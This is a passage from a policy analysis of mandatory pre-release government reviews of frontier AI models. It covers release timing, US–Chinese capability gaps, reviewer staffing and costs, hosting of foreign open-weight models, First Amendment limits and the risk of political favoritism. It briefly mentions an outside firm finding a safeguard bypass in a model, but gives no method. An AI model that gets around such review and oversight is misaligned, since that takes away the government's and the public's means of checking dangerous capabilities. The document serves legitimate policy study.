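If the developer may release the model when the reviewer hasn't responded in time, the rules for the incomplete file and the update determine whether the finding arrives before the weights are out. If the interruptions are counted, the developer still has two days to call off publication. But the hold has expired, so the developer can publish unless someone has a separate power to stop it. If release instead requires a response from the reviewer, the weights can't come out before the finding, but the public waits 12 days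 longer for the hosted model. It would have waited just as long if the reviewer had found nothing.

A law with a different default for each stage would do better in this case. The hosted model would open on April 8, and the weights would stay private until the reviewer decided. Users could exploit the flaw for 12 days before the developer learned of it and began a repair, but nobody would have a permanent copy of the model. If the reviewer had found nothing, its lateness would not have delayed the release, because the weights weren't due until April 22. The developer would still need protection against a reviewer that never decides, such as the right to ask a court to set a final date.

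## What would a hold cost, and where would it not reach?

A deployment hold would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it couldn't bind a developer in Beijing. The US government doesn't yet have enough testers to run a hold. American courts might strike it down as a restraint on speech, and officials might use it to help their friends.

### Is a month too long?

Amodei says the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. A 30-day hold would halve a developer's two-month lead if its rival didn't have to wait, but would leave the lead unchanged if both did. The delays also wouldn't accumulate from one model to the next, as long as developers could keep working during the hold. The drawback is that each model would come out a month later, so customers would always be using slightly older models.

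The objection is stronger when it concerns competition with China, because Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait. The CAISI estimates below come from National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and the other estimates come from AISI.

| Trailing model | What it trails | Gap | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best US models, overall | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
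| GLM-5.2 | Best US models, overall | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Best closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Open models of January to September 2025 | Best closed models, on hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |

The gap between US and Chinese models is nearly the same as the gap between closed and open ones, because the strongest US models are closed and the strongest Chinese models are mostly open. If the gap is six months, a 30-day hold would cut American users' head start to about five months.

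*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, argues that a pause also gives China more time to steal from American companies and overtake them. But a hold on public release doesn't stop a US developer from working on its next model, and it could slow some competitors. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They can't distill a US model until they have access to it.

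The Trump administration has kept its own review voluntary. The White House told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". Security professionals disagree about how much a month of review would achieve. In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian calls 30 days sufficient because the risks fall into known categories. Diana Kelley of Noma Security replies that the risks keep changing after release, as companies connect a model to their data and critical systems. Both could be right, because a month may be long enough to test for known dangers but can't show how people will use the model a year later.

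### Defenders have to wait too

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers can download a similar model without the safeguards. If the gap is four to seven months and defenders have no access to the new model during a 30-day hold, they lose between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

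More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the June shutdown of Fable 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites the letter's argument that such controls keep security teams from finding weaknesses before attackers do.

Early access for defenders is a partial answer. If the first partners include the makers of widely used browsers and operating systems, their repairs will reach millions of people who never use the model. But Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told SC Media that limiting the best tools to a small group leaves out most cybersecurity practitioners. A hospital with old, custom-built software gets little help from a preview for 20 large organizations. Admitting several hundred vetted defenders would help more organizations,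 but it would also increase the risk that a participant leaks access.

### How many testers would a hold need?

CAISI is poorly equipped to run a compulsory review. Its budget is small, and it has had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed one within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

CAISI has about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AISI has almost six times that and more than three times the staff. Transformer also notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

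A rough estimate of the staff a hold would need starts with the number of releases. Anthropic released at least five models or pairs of models between April and November 2026, and OpenAI at least three. A hold wouldn't cover all of them, so suppose that each of the five major US developers has six covered releases a year, or 30 in total. The other assumptions are:

- Each review takes eight testers 20 business days, with two testers each on hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards.
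- A third of the models need a second review of the same length, which makes 40 reviews a year.
- Each tester works 220 days a year and spends half of them on reviews and half on designing new tests.

The 40 reviews then take 6,400 working days, and each tester can supply 110 a year, so the reviewer needs about 58 testers. At $300,000 each for pay, benefits and office costs, they would cost about $17 million a year. Computing could add less than expected. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, although newer models and other tests may cost far more.

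On these assumptions, CAISI's regular $10 million isn't enough. The $20 million in a bill to write the center into law would pay for the testers but leave little for managers, computing and secure facilities. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would cover the work even if it cost four times the amount estimated here. These sums are small compared with the cost of developing the models. Hiring may be harder than funding, because people who can do this testing earn much more at private companies, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress.

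Releases also come in bunches. Anthropic released two models in September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between them. A review team staffed for an average month would fall behind, and the default rule would apply to the models it hadn't finished reviewing.

That problem is built into the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Unlike the proposals compared earlier, this bill includes a real standstill. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A shortage of testers would therefore let developers release unreviewed models,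 including open weights if the bill treats them like other releases. The NSA specializes in codes and computer security, so it would also need help with the biological and chemical tests the bill requires.

Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. They could still do some of the unclassified work. An outside company, for example, found the bypass in Fable 5. Gottheimer's bill and the others will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the new majority to take up AI but say it is unclear what form that will take.

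### Models published abroad

Moonshot could publish the weights of Kimi K3 from Beijing regardless of American law, and it had good commercial reasons to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that a company short of chips can publish its weights and let other companies run the model on their computers. Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch.

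This reliance on other companies gives the US government some influence, because many of the hosts are American. A hosting rule could bar them from offering a foreign model until reviewers had tested it. The rule would matter most for models like Kimi K3, which are too large for a home computer. The administration has considered security requirements and liability for American hosts, as well as sanctions on Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if regulators scare off the large hosts, startups will turn to "sketchier providers".

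Procurement rules are easier to enforce but cover less. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A supplier might then drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions. But a private company that doesn't sell to the government could keep using Chinese models.

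An import ban would be the weakest tool against misuse. Anyone could download the weights from a foreign site, and a criminal abroad could use them to attack an American hospital without breaking the ban. Limits on chips work earlier, by making strong models harder to train. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for chip sales to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Such limits do nothing about models that already exist. They may also encourage developers to publish their weights, since Chan thinks the chip shortage is one reason Chinese developers do so.

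Foreign models also reduce the value of a domestic hold. The earlier calculation assumed that a flaw's harm would last a year, and a hold on open weights broke even if the daily harm was about 3.3 times the daily cost of delay. If a foreign open model offers the same dangerous ability after five and a half months, the hold prevents 165 days of harm instead of 365, and the daily harm has to be about 7 times the daily cost for the hold to break even.

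American open-weight developers have the best reason to complain, because they would have to wait while their closest competitors didn't. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to the Commerce Department, argues that open models increase competition and have particular advantages for nonprofits. A hold could limit this damage by exempting open models that are no more dangerous than models already available for download.

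### Can the government make a developer wait before publishing?

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

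The government did win such an order in 1979, when a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. But a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case as moot. This was pre-emption by release, even though *The Progressive* had obeyed the order.

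Two cases from the 1990s are closer to AI. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before it did, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

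It is unclear whether this protection extends to model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally doesn't, because weights are instructions for a machine and even experts can't read them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's argument that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make every padlock speech.

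Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that a digital photograph is also unreadable without software. He adds that developers express a point of view when they choose the training text, so a model trained on Fox News would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. This is a strong argument against a rule about a model's political opinions, but a weaker one against a hold based on hacking ability, which concerns what the model can do.

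Users of a hosted model receive its answers but never the weights, so the question there is whether the answers are protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, whereas Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that they deserve less protection or none. If TechFreedom is right, a hold on a hosted model would keep protected speech from everyone who wanted to use the model. A hold on weights alone would affect fewer people, since most can use the hosted version. But publishing weights looks more like what Bernstein wanted to do. Courts could therefore treat the two kinds of release differently, and it is hard to predict which they would protect more.

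Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organizations, think a licensing system could survive a legal challenge whether or not it restricts speech. If it does, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A 30-day hold that ends by default could meet these conditions fairly easily. A rule that keeps weights private until the reviewer decides, however long that takes, would be much easier to challenge. The right to ask a court for a final date would help protect such a rule.

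The standard of proof would also depend on what the reviewer tests. A judge might find that a rule against giving instructions for biological weapons targets the content of speech. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and a narrow rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that they were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could also support a ban on help with biological weapons, but they expect rules about speculative risks, such as losing control of AI, to be harder to defend.

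These questions are unsettled. According to LawAI, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI's free-speech challenge to the law would eventually succeed. The case is on appeal.

### Favoritism and large companies

A reviewer that can delay a release can also favor one company or political party over another. An article from the Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or a president holding back a model that competes with one from a company his family has invested in. The article doesn't claim either has happened, but officials following secret rules could do either without the public finding out.

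The treatment of Anthropic makes this worry more plausible. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it resisted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. EFF calls this retaliation but leaves open whether the later order against Fable 5 was punishment or a misguided security measure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for products that can create expressive content. Amazon's report gave officials a real safety reason to look at Fable 5, so the order isn't good evidence of political revenge. Transformer's account is still troubling because it describes a struggle among the president's advisers in which CAISI's tests had little influence.

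CAISI's independence has weakened since then. In October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics worry the White House might alter or mute unwelcome findings, while others think the move could bring the center more attention and money, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

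Large companies may benefit from a hold even if officials are fair, because they can afford lawyers, test records and a month without income from a new model, while a startup may not. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse dangerous releases, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft put its strictest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like the threshold in Anthropic's framework, that spares small companies even if their models are dangerous. Basing review fees on revenue would make review easier for small companies to afford without exempting anyone.

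Several proposals would make favoritism harder. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. She points out that export rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption must be before controls apply, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Center for American Progress wants officials to disclose any restriction, and wants courts and perhaps Congress to be able to overturn it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have ended its audit and transparency rules after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

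Written reasons would have helped in June, when Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions on Anthropic were necessary. A company that knows the reason can fix the fault or show a judge that officials let a competitor release a model with the same fault. A fixed end date limits the damage even if the reasons are false. If a hold expires after 30 days unless a judge extends it, a hostile official can cost a company a month of sales but can't keep its model off the market indefinitely.
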